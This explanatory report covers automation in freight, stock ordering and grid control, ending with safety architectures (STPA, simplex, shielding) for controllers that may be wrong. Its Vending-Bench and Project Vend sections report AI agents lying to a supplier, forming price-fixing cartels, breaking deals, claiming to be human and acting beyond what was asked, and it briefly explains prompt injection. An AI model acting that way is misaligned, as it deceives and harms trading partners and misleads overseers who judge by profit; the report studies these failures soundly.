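Mining & Quarry World states that investigators had linked none of the derailments to the trains being driverless. That may well be true of the wagons that left the track, since a broken rail or a worn wheel can also derail a train with a driver. Without an investigation, the claim is harder to accept for a train that hit another train.

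Mining Monthly adds that the moving train in the May 2024 crash was on its way to help the other, which had broken down. Signalling normally keeps a train out of a stretch of track occupied by another train, but a rescue requires one to enter it. A rescue is therefore a new situation for a system that otherwise repeats the same journey, even on familiar track with a familiar train. Whether this contributed to the crash is for the rail safety regulator to determine. The regulator was still investigating when the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) decided not to, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. Rio Tinto has said it is confident in its signalling, AutoHaul and its procedures, as OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reports.

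Mining Monthly counts the May 2024 crash as Rio Tinto's third derailment since 2023, so including the one in 2022 there have been at least four. If all four involved driverless trains and about 50 trains ran for the five years from 2019, the rate is very roughly one derailment per 60 train-years. This ignores how far each train travelled, and a fair comparison would need the same figure for railways with drivers.

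Trains with drivers in the same region have had serious accidents too. In November 2018, a loaded ore train belonging to BHP, another mining company, ran away, and the company deliberately derailed it. The train weighed 42,500 tonnes, and the accident destroyed 245 ore cars and 2 km of track, according to ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). The investigators blamed poor risk assessment and an unclear instruction to drivers. In March 2024, another BHP train hit a stationary one at low speed at 4:30 am. Its driver had been sleeping badly and was under stress, according to ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024). Automation would eliminate driver fatigue but not poor risk assessment, because people also write the procedures for driverless trains.

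### Driverless trucks on public roads

Aurora Innovation, a US company, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. At first an observer sat in the back. A few weeks later the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for the observer to sit behind the wheel while the truck still contained prototype parts (ABC15, *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*, 2026). Aurora said the observer never interacted with the truck in driverless mode from either seat.

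In July 2026, Aurora launched a new fleet of trucks with nobody in the front seats. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that a member of the roadside assistance team may ride in the back on some trips, but doesn't drive or supervise the driving. Aurora then had ten driverless routes in the southern US. Its competitor Kodiak had a safety observer on its Dallas to Houston runs in September 2026 and planned to run without one by the end of the year.

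Aurora also monitors trips remotely, according to TribLive. A remote employee can help a truck that has stopped, but can't intervene in time to prevent an imminent crash, so the truck has to brake, steer around obstacles and pull over by itself.

Stopping is less safe on a motorway than in a warehouse, because other vehicles can hit a truck on the hard shoulder. A human driver would put warning triangles on the road. US authorities have given Aurora a five-year exemption that lets its driverless trucks use warning lights on the cab instead, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article for investors. Someone still has to drive out and fix the truck, so Aurora is arranging for companies that already repair ordinary fleets to do it.

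Aurora's fleet is small and has grown more slowly than planned. Early in 2026 the company had 30 trucks, ten of them without a driver, and expected more than 200 by the end of the year. By early December, it had built or deployed just over 20 of the new trucks and planned to add 20 a week. At that rate, it would have about 100 new trucks by the end of the year. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) attributes the delay to late hardware and quality checks on components. These are manufacturing problems, so the delay isn't evidence of how well the trucks drive.

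Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. In January, at 250,000 miles, the company reported no collisions "attributed" to its system, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026). The count is Aurora's own and leaves out any collisions it blamed on others. The mileage is also much too low to estimate the rate of fatal crashes, since trucks with human drivers typically cover tens of millions of miles per fatal crash.

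Those miles were also easier than average, because fog, rain and high winds kept the fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. Staying within that operating envelope was sensible, but human drivers' records include many journeys in bad weather. Aurora says its newer software can handle these conditions. If so, the trucks will now drive in worse weather, and their 2025 record will be a poorer guide to their future safety.

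Driverless trucks are economically attractive because they don't need rest. One can drive the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours, according to Jacobs (2026), in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. US rules allow a driver 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest, and require a half-hour break after eight hours, so a single driver would need at least 25.5 hours at the same speed. Two drivers taking turns could avoid most of the delay, but the customer would have to pay both. The business is still tiny, with Aurora losing $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

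### Ordering stock without asking anyone

Shops and warehouses have automated much of their stock ordering for decades. Automatic replenishment usually has four parts:

1. A forecast estimates daily demand from past sales and known events, such as promotions.
2. A reorder point sets the stock level at which the program buys more.
3. The program sends an order to the supplier.
4. An exception queue holds unusual orders until a person has looked at them.

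The reorder point has to cover the lead time, which is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods:

reorder point = mean demand over the lead time + safety stock

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day, delivery takes 4 days, and the shop wants 60 units of safety stock. The reorder point is 100 × 4 + 60 = 460. The program orders when stock falls to 460, and if sales are average, 60 units are left when the delivery arrives. It has to count goods already on order as part of the stock, or it would order again every day until the delivery came.

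The 60 units protect against higher-than-expected sales. If daily sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 18 units, sales over four days have a standard deviation of 18 × √4 = 36. If those four-day sales follow a bell curve, a reserve of 60 is enough about 95% of the time.

That calculation assumes that delivery always takes exactly four days. If the lead time itself has a standard deviation of one day, the standard deviation of sales during the lead time becomes:

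√(4 × 18² + 100² × 1²) ≈ 106

The same 60 units are now enough only about 71% of the time, and the shop would need about 175 to get back to 95%. Because the program's arithmetic was correct in both cases, a buyer who knows the supplier has become unreliable can do more good by correcting the lead time than by checking individual orders.

Most orders go out without human review, and only those in the exception queue wait for approval. A company might hold any order that is three times the usual size, or any order for a new product, since overrides in the retail experiments helped most with new products. The thresholds matter because staff have limited time to check orders. If the program places 10,000 orders a day and holds 1% of them, a buyer who spends three minutes on each held order needs five hours. At 5%, the reviews take 25 hours, and staff will probably start approving orders without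 reading them.

The queue also can't catch an order that the program never places. Suppose thieves empty a shelf, but the computer still shows 500 units in stock, which is above the reorder point of 460, so the program orders nothing. Because nobody can buy the product, recorded stock never falls, and the shelf stays empty until someone looks at it. A rule that flags products whose sales suddenly stop would help, as would regular counts by hand.

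### How small corrections grow along a supply chain

A single bad order usually costs little, because a shop can sell surplus soup later. But as orders pass up the supply chain, small changes in sales can turn into large swings in production. This is called the bullwhip effect, after the way a flick of the wrist makes a large wave at the end of a whip.

Suppose the shop now orders every day to bring its stock and outstanding orders up to a target of four days of forecast demand plus 60 units. Its forecast is the average of the last five days' sales. Sales then rise from 100 to 110 a day and stay there. After the first day, the average is 102, so the target rises from 460 to 4 × 102 + 60 = 468. The shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 8 more to reach the new target, so a 10% rise in sales raises its order by 18%, to 118 units.

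If the shop's supplier uses the same rule, it treats those 118 units as demand and makes the same kind of correction. Each company multiplies the change by 1 + 4/5 = 1.8:

| Company | Units on the first day | Rise above normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's customers buy | 110 | 10% |
| Shop orders | 118 | 18% |
| Wholesaler orders | 132 | 32% |
| Manufacturer orders | 158 | 58% |

The extra orders end after five days, when the shop's forecast levels off at 110. The shop's orders then fall from 118 units to 110, so the wholesaler lowers its target and orders only about 104, fewer than customers are buying. A manufacturer that hired staff for the surge may now have too little work for them.

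Sales don't have to change permanently for this to happen. With a lead time of L days and an average over p days, the shop's order on any day is:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p days earlier

If daily sales vary randomly and independently, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of sales is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 4 and p = 5, the ratio is 3.88, so the shop's orders vary about twice as much as its sales, measured by standard deviation. Averaging over 20 days instead reduces the ratio to 1.48, but the shop's orders then adjust more slowly to a real change in demand.

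Companies also add to the swings when they save up orders to fill a truck, buy early during promotions, or ask for more than they need because they expect a shortage. People did this long before software ordered stock, and a panicking buyer may well make the swings worse than a fixed rule would. Automation's particular danger is that thousands of shops may run the same program with the same settings. If a heatwave or a rumour raises sales everywhere on the same day, they all over-order at once, which is a common-cause failure.

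An exception queue is poorly suited to preventing this, because an order for 118 units instead of 100 looks normal. Someone has to watch the total. A company can compare its total orders with its total sales and pause the program if they diverge. It can also send its sales figures to suppliers, so that the manufacturer knows 110 units were sold instead of guessing demand from an order for 132.

### Features that make a logistics task suitable

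The industry is a poor guide to which tasks can run unattended. A truck is much easier to leave unattended on a mine road than on a motorway, because the mine's operator can control who uses the road and close it when it rains. A port's stacking crane runs unattended except when a truck driver is parked underneath it.

A moving machine is a good candidate for running unattended when its owner controls who comes near it, when it can stop quickly without creating another danger, and when the work is steady enough for the benefits to outweigh the loss of flexibility. Separate protection also matters, because even a well-controlled machine sometimes fails, as at Erith. Special jobs, such as rescuing another train, need their own assessment even if the company has already shown that a train can run unattended from mine to port.

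The best candidates for unattended ordering are frequent orders for products with plenty of sales history, where someone can cancel or absorb a mistake. Tinned soup meets these conditions, but a hospital's supply of a rare blood type doesn't, even if the same software could order both. The company also needs to know how much harm the orders could do together. It might reasonably let a program order 18% more soup for one shop without approval, but require a person to approve the same increase across all its shops.

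## Can learned controllers and AI agents take over the decisions people still make?

Most of the unattended systems described so far do one narrow job, such as cooling a building or reordering soup. People still make broader decisions, such as how to rearrange a power grid when a line overloads, or which supplier to buy from and at what price. Researchers are testing learned controllers on the grid problems and AI agents on buying and selling. Some of these systems have outperformed people or ordinary controllers in simulation, but hardly any are allowed to act alone where a mistake would be expensive.

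### Competitions to run a simulated grid

An operator can often relieve an overloaded line by changing the grid's topology, meaning which lines connect to which. At a large substation, the operator can split the lines into two separate groups, which reroutes the power. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But there are too many options for any operator to compare them all. Six lines at a substation can be divided between two groups in 32 ways (2⁶ ÷ 2, because swapping the groups changes nothing), so ten such substations have 32¹⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

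RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to test how well learned controllers could handle this. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) explains the rules. At each step, the program receives the complete state of a simulated grid and chooses an action. It can change the grid's topology, which is cheap, or the output of power stations, which costs more. A simulator then calculates the new flow on every line. The goal is to keep customers supplied for the whole scenario. The score depends on the cost of running the grid, with a heavy penalty for a blackout, but entrants can design their own reward for training.

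According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the contest grid grew from 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019 to 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020. The winning program in 2019 learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In 2020, a team of reinforcement-learning specialists who had already won the "Learning to Run" and "Learning to Move" contests won one of the year's two contests.

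*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concludes that the first contest showed real-time topology control was possible, but the entries fell well short of the best achievable result. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the research as still at an early stage and warns that entrants partly tailored their methods to the competitions. The competing programs also had an advantage over real operators, such as those in Spain before the 2025 blackout, because they could see the whole network.

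Researchers are still working on the problem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) borrows from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and looking ahead at possible moves. Looking ahead should suit topology control, because a simulator can calculate the effect of each switch before anyone operates it.

### A learned controller with two safety checks

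*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tests a learned replacement for automatic generation control, the program that adjusts generators to correct an area's imbalance. The controller is a decision transformer, which uses the same type of neural network as a language model. Instead of predicting the next word, it predicts the next action from recent measurements, recent actions and a target score.

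Shamseldein trained the controller on 12 hours of simulated operation, during which an ordinary PID controller ran the grid with random noise added to its commands. In use, the trained controller is given a target score higher than any in the training examples, which should make it combine the best parts of different examples. It learns entirely from records, so training requires no experiments on a live grid.

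Every tenth of a second, the controller looks at the last 3.2 seconds and proposes a change in output for each of 48 generators. Software then checks the proposal twice:

1. The first check predicts the flow on each of 233 lines, using the same kind of equation as RTE's NAZA controllers. It also checks voltages and limits how far each generator can move in one step.
2. The second check treats the whole grid as one large spinning machine and predicts its frequency over the next second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where load shedding starts, or change by more than 0.5 Hz a second.

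If either check fails, the ordinary controller decides instead. Without damping, the second check comes down to:

rate of change of frequency = 60 × imbalance ÷ (2H)

The imbalance is the shortage or surplus of power as a share of generating capacity. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full output. Shamseldein replaced the 14 largest generators with wind turbines, which reduced H from about 5.2 to 3.1 seconds. A 5% shortage would then make the frequency fall by 60 × 0.05 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 0.48 Hz a second, just inside the limit, compared with 0.29 Hz a second before the change.

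In 22 simulated episodes of 40 seconds each, the learned controller reduced the accumulated area control error by more than 99%, but the ordinary controller's error was already tiny. It averaged 0.26 megawatt-seconds, equivalent to being 1 MW out for about a quarter of a second. The simulator forced supply and demand to balance at every step, so any controller would have looked good, and Shamseldein accepts that the percentage could mislead by itself. The lowest frequency was 59.407 Hz with both controllers, barely above the load-shedding threshold. In a separate stability analysis, the ordinary controller more than doubled the damping of the main oscillation between New York and New England, while the learned controller added none. Shamseldein argues that this type of analysis can't capture how the learned controller works.

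The safety checks replaced only 0.78% of the learned controller's actions in the main test. But when Shamseldein ran it on the original grid, with its full inertia, they replaced 99.9%, apparently because the controller had learned to run a grid with less inertia. The ordinary controller took over and kept the frequency steady, so the safety checks worked, but the learned controller was useless there.

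The checks also miss some kinds of instability. Treating the grid as one machine hides oscillations in which generators in one region swing against those in another, and neither check can rule out a gradual voltage collapse. The Iberian blackout began with oscillations and a voltage problem, although in that case the voltage rose instead of falling.

All the training data came from a simulator, and Shamseldein didn't test delayed or corrupted measurements. Of 20 cases in which a line failed, 19 produced no result because the power-flow calculation didn't reach a solution, so there is almost no evidence of how this controller would cope with losing a line, which every grid has to survive. Even a better simulation would contain only the faults its designers knew about. A simulation based on Spain's rules, for example, would have missed the relays that tripped at too low a voltage.

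### When many operators have AI

A controller that works well for one company may cause trouble when many companies use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explored this with a simplified model of a grid. Some players generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each player's payoff depends on its own costs or benefits, minus a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. At each step, the model picks one player at random to change how much it generates or buys. The probability that it chooses option a is proportional to:

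exp(T × u(a))

Here u(a) is the payoff from option a, and T controls how consistently the player picks the best option. Players usually choose well but occasionally choose badly.

The paper represents AI mainly as a wider choice of actions. Players without AI can consider only options close to what they are already doing, while players with AI can consider every option. In the simulations, 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players on each side of the market had AI, and each case had 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

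With three AI players on each side, the grid quickly reached a good and fairly stable result. Total welfare averaged about −16,000, and the best possible value is close to zero. With six or more on each side, some runs drifted down to around −4.5 million, and this happened more often as the number of AI players rose. When every player had the full range of options, no run that settled at this worse level recovered.

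The wider choice can do harm. Suppose a generator producing 100 MW can change its output by only 10 MW at a time. A bad choice creates a 10 MW mismatch, which the next player can probably correct. If the generator can jump to 500 MW, one bad choice can create a 400 MW mismatch, and players limited to 10 MW steps would need 40 moves to remove it.

Restricting the AI players to nearby options prevented the drift. But the total settled at about −970,000, much worse than with a few unrestricted players, so some freedom to make large moves evidently helped.

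These results are a reason to study the problem further, but they can't be used to predict what would happen on a real grid. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their own model has no lines that can overload. They also tested three other advantages that AI might bring (faster decisions, more reliable communications and more consistent choice of the best option), and none caused the drift. The danger in this model therefore comes from combining large moves with occasional random mistakes, and an AI that rarely made such mistakes might avoid it. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or using AI only in positions where a bad decision has little effect on the rest of the grid.

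### AI agents in control rooms

In November 2024 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper that presented AI in real-time operations mainly as an aid to operators. Since then, companies have started to offer AI agents to grid operators. California's grid operator, CAISO, announced in 2025 that it would test OATI's software to help staff work through outage reports. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes a panel at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal, where OATI, CAISO and two research organisations discussed their experience, including three deployments moving from pilot to production. OATI sells this software, so its account is likely to be favourable.

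No grid operator appears to have publicly reported letting an AI agent open a breaker or change a plant's output without a person's approval. This is consistent with the cyber-security agencies' advice against using language models for safety decisions. Learned controllers are also little used on the main grid, where Shamseldein describes their use in real control rooms as virtually non-existent.

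An agent with no access to the controls can still contribute to an accident. If it summarises 200 outage reports and omits one, the operator may send power down a line that is out of service. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the US Department of Energy, therefore pairs utilities' uses of AI with an assessment of the consequences. A summary is safer if it links to the original reports and the operator has time to read the important ones.

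### The beer game

Researchers have tested agents more thoroughly in supply chains, where they can use the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players each run one company in the chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Every week, they decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players try to minimize the total cost, which includes charges for beer they store and orders they can't fill. They usually produce a strong bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step up the chain.

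Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents and compared their results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Agents using GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred about twice the students' costs. Costs were 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. With a budget limit, shared data and better instructions, the Qwen-3 4B agents' costs were 80% lower.

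Each model's results varied widely around its average. The table shows the results of 30 identical 25-week games for each model, played before the researchers added limits or shared data. Variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Costliest game | Variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
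| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. The costliest games played by GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick therefore cost more than the average student game. Students' results also vary, so a complete comparison would need their costliest games as well.

Students are also an easy standard to beat. Long and colleagues cite research showing that experienced managers perform about as well, but companies already use software to order stock. In John Sterman's 1989 study of the game, human teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple benchmark rule. If that ratio held here, agents that cut the students' costs by 80% would still incur twice the rule's costs.

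The variation between runs gets worse further up the chain, which Long and colleagues call the agent bullwhip effect. They separate the variance of an order q into two parts, where D is customer demand:

var(q) = var(E[q | D]) + E[var(q | D)]

The first part comes from changes in demand. The second comes from the agents and remains even when demand is the same every time. To isolate it, the researchers fixed demand at 4 units a week. A sensible fixed rule would settle on ordering 4 units every week, but the agents' orders differed between runs. The differences were small at the retailer and large at the factory, and they grew over the weeks.

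Taking the model's most common answer didn't help, even with 100 answers per order. Long and colleagues think the models lack a stable ordering rule and repeat the same errors, such as failing to count beer that is already on its way, a mistake ordinary replenishment software doesn't make.

Two other measures did help. A fixed budget, which stopped agents from placing huge orders after running out of stock, reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Extra training worked better, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers had the model play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. However, training a separate model for each of the four companies, using only that company's costs, didn't prevent the extreme orders. Companies in real supply chains may not want to share their costs, so the best version of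 this training could be hard to use.

Telling every agent the current customer demand improved all the models' performance, but adding five weeks of history and analysis made the more advanced models perform worse than with current demand alone.

Other experiments gave partly different results on stability. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) finds that language-model agents order short-sightedly and produce a bullwhip effect, as people do, but make more stable decisions than people. Its agents combine a language model with a rule-based structure, which may explain the difference. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses the beer game to test a method for scoring how much autonomy to give an agent, but the simulation is an undemanding test of a score meant for real companies.

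### A simulated vending business

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has an agent run a whole business rather than choose one number a week, as in the beer game. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It chooses products, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and refund demands. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

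In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with an average of about $11,182 from a starting balance of $500, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Nobody has run the business by hand for a simulated year, but Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much.

An average of five runs can also hide a failure. In the original 2025 version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 but finished its worst run with less than the $500 it started with. Newer models usually do better, but Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A company that upgraded a working agent to the newer model without retesting it could have lost money.

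Andon Labs also puts several agents in the same market. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began coordinating prices by email once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

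Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes similar conduct by another model. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, but it raises the agent's bank balance, which the test uses as its score. An overseer who looked only at profit would have rated these runs highly.

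### Project Vend

The AI company Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent set prices and managed stock. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

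A second *Project Vend* report by Anthropic (2025) covers later versions that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credits better tools and, above all, fixed procedures. For example, Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. It still could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

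Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, so the manager tended to approve the mistakes it was meant to catch. A company that uses one AI agent to approve another's purchases should expect the same common-cause problem.

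The improved shop was still easy to manipulate. Claudius and the manager agreed to buy onions at a fixed price months in advance, then dropped the plan when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on votes that nobody had shown it.

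Outsiders were harder on the agents than Anthropic's staff. Futurism reports that a version in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The experiments have continued. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines where agents made all the business decisions and people were available to help with ordering and restocking. By June 2026, the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

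### How agents fail

Some of these failures would matter far more on a grid or in a hospital's supply chain than in an office shop, and an agent's average performance is a poor guide to them. If a company uses agents to order medicine for 100 hospitals, a good average doesn't help the hospital whose agent ordered too little.

Even a low error rate can also do serious damage over a long task. A run of Vending-Bench 2 involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If an agent makes an irreparable mistake once in every 1,000 messages on average, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without one. If it makes one in every 10,000, the chance is 74%. Agents notice and correct some errors, so this calculation applies only to those they can't undo, such as a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

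Agents are also vulnerable to manipulation through the text they read. An attacker has to interfere with a protection relay's measurements or settings to make it act wrongly, but anybody can email a purchasing agent. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it may treat a sentence in a supplier's message as an order from its owner. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. Employees could often get what they wanted from Claudius by an even simpler method, making an unsupported claim. In a control room, a false note in a maintenance report could lead an agent to treat a line as ready for use.

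Finally, an agent may do things that nobody asked it to do. Unlike a thermostat, an agent with email can offer to hire a security guard. Newer models also have this problem. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5, while running a simulated vending business, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

### Letting agents propose and software check

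Optimists have a good reply to much of this. Agents are improving quickly, so any list of their failures soon goes out of date. In the beer game, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and Project Vend went from losing money to mostly making it within a year. Agents can also be limited to proposing actions, with ordinary fixed-rule software checking each proposal before it is carried out, as in Shamseldein's controller.

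Handing decisions to learned controllers and AI agents works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Topology control is a promising example. Nobody can search a million billion arrangements of a grid, but a power-flow calculation can quickly test whether a proposed one overloads a line. It doesn't matter much whether the proposal came from a learned controller, a language model or a guess, as long as the check covers every serious way the action could go wrong.

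That condition is hard to meet. Shamseldein's checks would miss some oscillations, and a budget limit would let through an affordable order for the wrong medicine. Buying and negotiating are especially hard to check because they depend so much on facts outside the software. A program could easily have confirmed that Claudius's onion contract was within budget and reasonably priced, but it would have caught the legal problem only if someone had included a rule about onions.

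## How can a safe system be built around a controller that may be wrong?

Before engineers can guard against a controller's mistakes, they have to work out which ones are dangerous.

The central idea is to make safety depend on a small part of the system that people can check completely, and to assume that the rest may be wrong. A neural network can contain millions of numbers, and nobody can confirm by reading them that it will never reconnect a power line while a crew is working on it. A lock that holds the line's breaker open while the crew is there is much simpler, and an engineer can test it in every position. If the lock works, the network may still waste money or keep customers waiting, but it can't electrocute the crew by closing that breaker.

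### Finding the dangerous commands

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding the commands that need such a safeguard. Older methods mostly look for components that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. In the Iberian blackout, for example, many relays disconnected power plants just as engineers had set them to. The analysis has four steps:

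1. List the losses to avoid, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a live line within somebody's reach.
2. Draw a diagram of who and what controls the equipment, including people, with the commands that go down and the measurements that come back.
3. Take each command in turn and work out how it could create a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause each of those cases, and write rules to prevent them.

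The third step is to consider four forms of failure. Suppose software gives the command "close this breaker" to reconnect a line after a repair.

| Form of failure | How it could do harm | A rule to prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | a hospital stays without power although the line is sound | alert an operator if the line is still dead after five minutes |
| Given wrongly | a crew is still working on the line | lock the breaker open until the crew signs off |
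| Given at the wrong time | both sides of the breaker are live but out of step, so a surge of current damages equipment | allow closing only when the two sides match |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | the signal ends before the breaker latches, or continues after a relay has opened it again | hold the signal for a fixed time and allow one closing per command |

The last row is the least obvious. If the line still has a fault, a relay opens the breaker again almost immediately. If the closing signal is still on, the breaker keeps reclosing onto the fault and may destroy itself. Engineers call this pumping, and breakers usually contain a device that prevents it.

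In the fourth step, the analysts might ask why the software would close the breaker while a crew was on the line. The crew's work permit might be in a different computer system, the message that work had finished might refer to the neighbouring line, or an AI agent might have misread a maintenance note. In all of these cases nothing has broken, and the same lock protects the crew. A company that replaces a fixed-rule controller with a neural network can therefore keep most of its safety rules, but it has to repeat the fourth step because the new controller will go wrong for different reasons.

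STPA doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is, and its results depend on what the analysts know. An analyst who had never heard of pumping could easily leave the last row blank.

### The simplex architecture

A lock works for a single command, but many controllers adjust equipment continuously, and no one adjustment is the dangerous one. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this by keeping a second controller ready. It has four parts:

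- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor measures the state of the equipment at regular intervals.
- The switching rule sets out when the backup takes over.

At each check, the monitor tests whether the backup could still keep the equipment safe if the advanced controller issued the worst possible commands until the next check. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still keep the equipment safe. Otherwise, the advanced controller stays in charge.

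Suppose a learned controller decides how much power to send through a transformer, which heats up as it carries more. The temperature must stay at or below 100°C. The advanced controller can raise it by at most 3°C before the next check. The backup cuts the load to a fixed low level and turns on all the fans, but these take time to work, so the temperature may rise by up to 2°C more. The highest temperature at which the advanced controller can stay in charge is therefore:

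100 − 3 − 2 = 95°C

If the monitor reads exactly 95°C, the temperature could reach at most 98°C by the next check. The monitor would then switch to the backup, and the temperature would peak at 100°C in the worst case. If the advanced controller kept running at 96°C, the temperature could reach 99°C by the next check and 101°C after the switch. The monitor must therefore switch whenever it reads above 95°C.

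This guarantee holds however bad the advanced controller's decisions are, because engineers can calculate the 3°C from how fast the transformer heats up at the highest load it could possibly carry. But both bounds, the thermometer and the timing of the checks must all be right. The table shows what happens if one of these is wrong and the monitor still switches above 95°C.

| What is really true | Temperature when the monitor last leaves the advanced controller in charge | Temperature at the next check | Peak |
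| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything is as assumed | 95°C | 98°C | 100°C |
| The advanced controller can add 5°C, not 3°C | 95°C | 100°C | 102°C |
| The backup lets it rise by 4°C, not 2°C | 95°C | 98°C | 102°C |
| The thermometer reads 1°C too low | 96°C | 99°C | 101°C |
| The monitor misses one check | 95°C | 101°C | 103°C |

If engineers had known about the 5°C or the 4°C, they would have set the monitor to switch above 93°C. More generally, if the temperature can rise by r degrees a minute, the checks are Δt minutes apart, the backup needs b degrees and the thermometer can be wrong by e degrees, then:

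switching temperature = limit − r × Δt − b − e

Checking more often gives the advanced controller more freedom. If the temperature can rise by 0.3°C a minute, checking every two minutes instead of every ten cuts the possible rise between checks from 3°C to 0.6°C. With an accurate thermometer, the monitor could then wait until 97.4°C before switching controllers. Engineers also need a rule for handing control back. If the advanced controller returned as soon as the temperature fell to 95°C, the two controllers might alternate for hours, so engineers might set the return temperature at 85°C.

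The method needs a backup that can keep the equipment safe, so it suits Google's cooling systems better than a glass furnace. A system can also be safe but useless, as Shamseldein's learned grid controller was when the software checks rejected 99.9% of its actions.

### Shielding

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions and leaves the controller in charge of the rest. In the simplex version of the transformer, the backup takes over completely at 96°C. A shield would instead check each load level separately at that temperature. If a high load could add 3°C before the next check, the shield would block it, because 96 + 3 + 2 = 101°C. If a medium load could add only 1°C, the shield would allow it, because 96 + 1 + 2 = 99°C.

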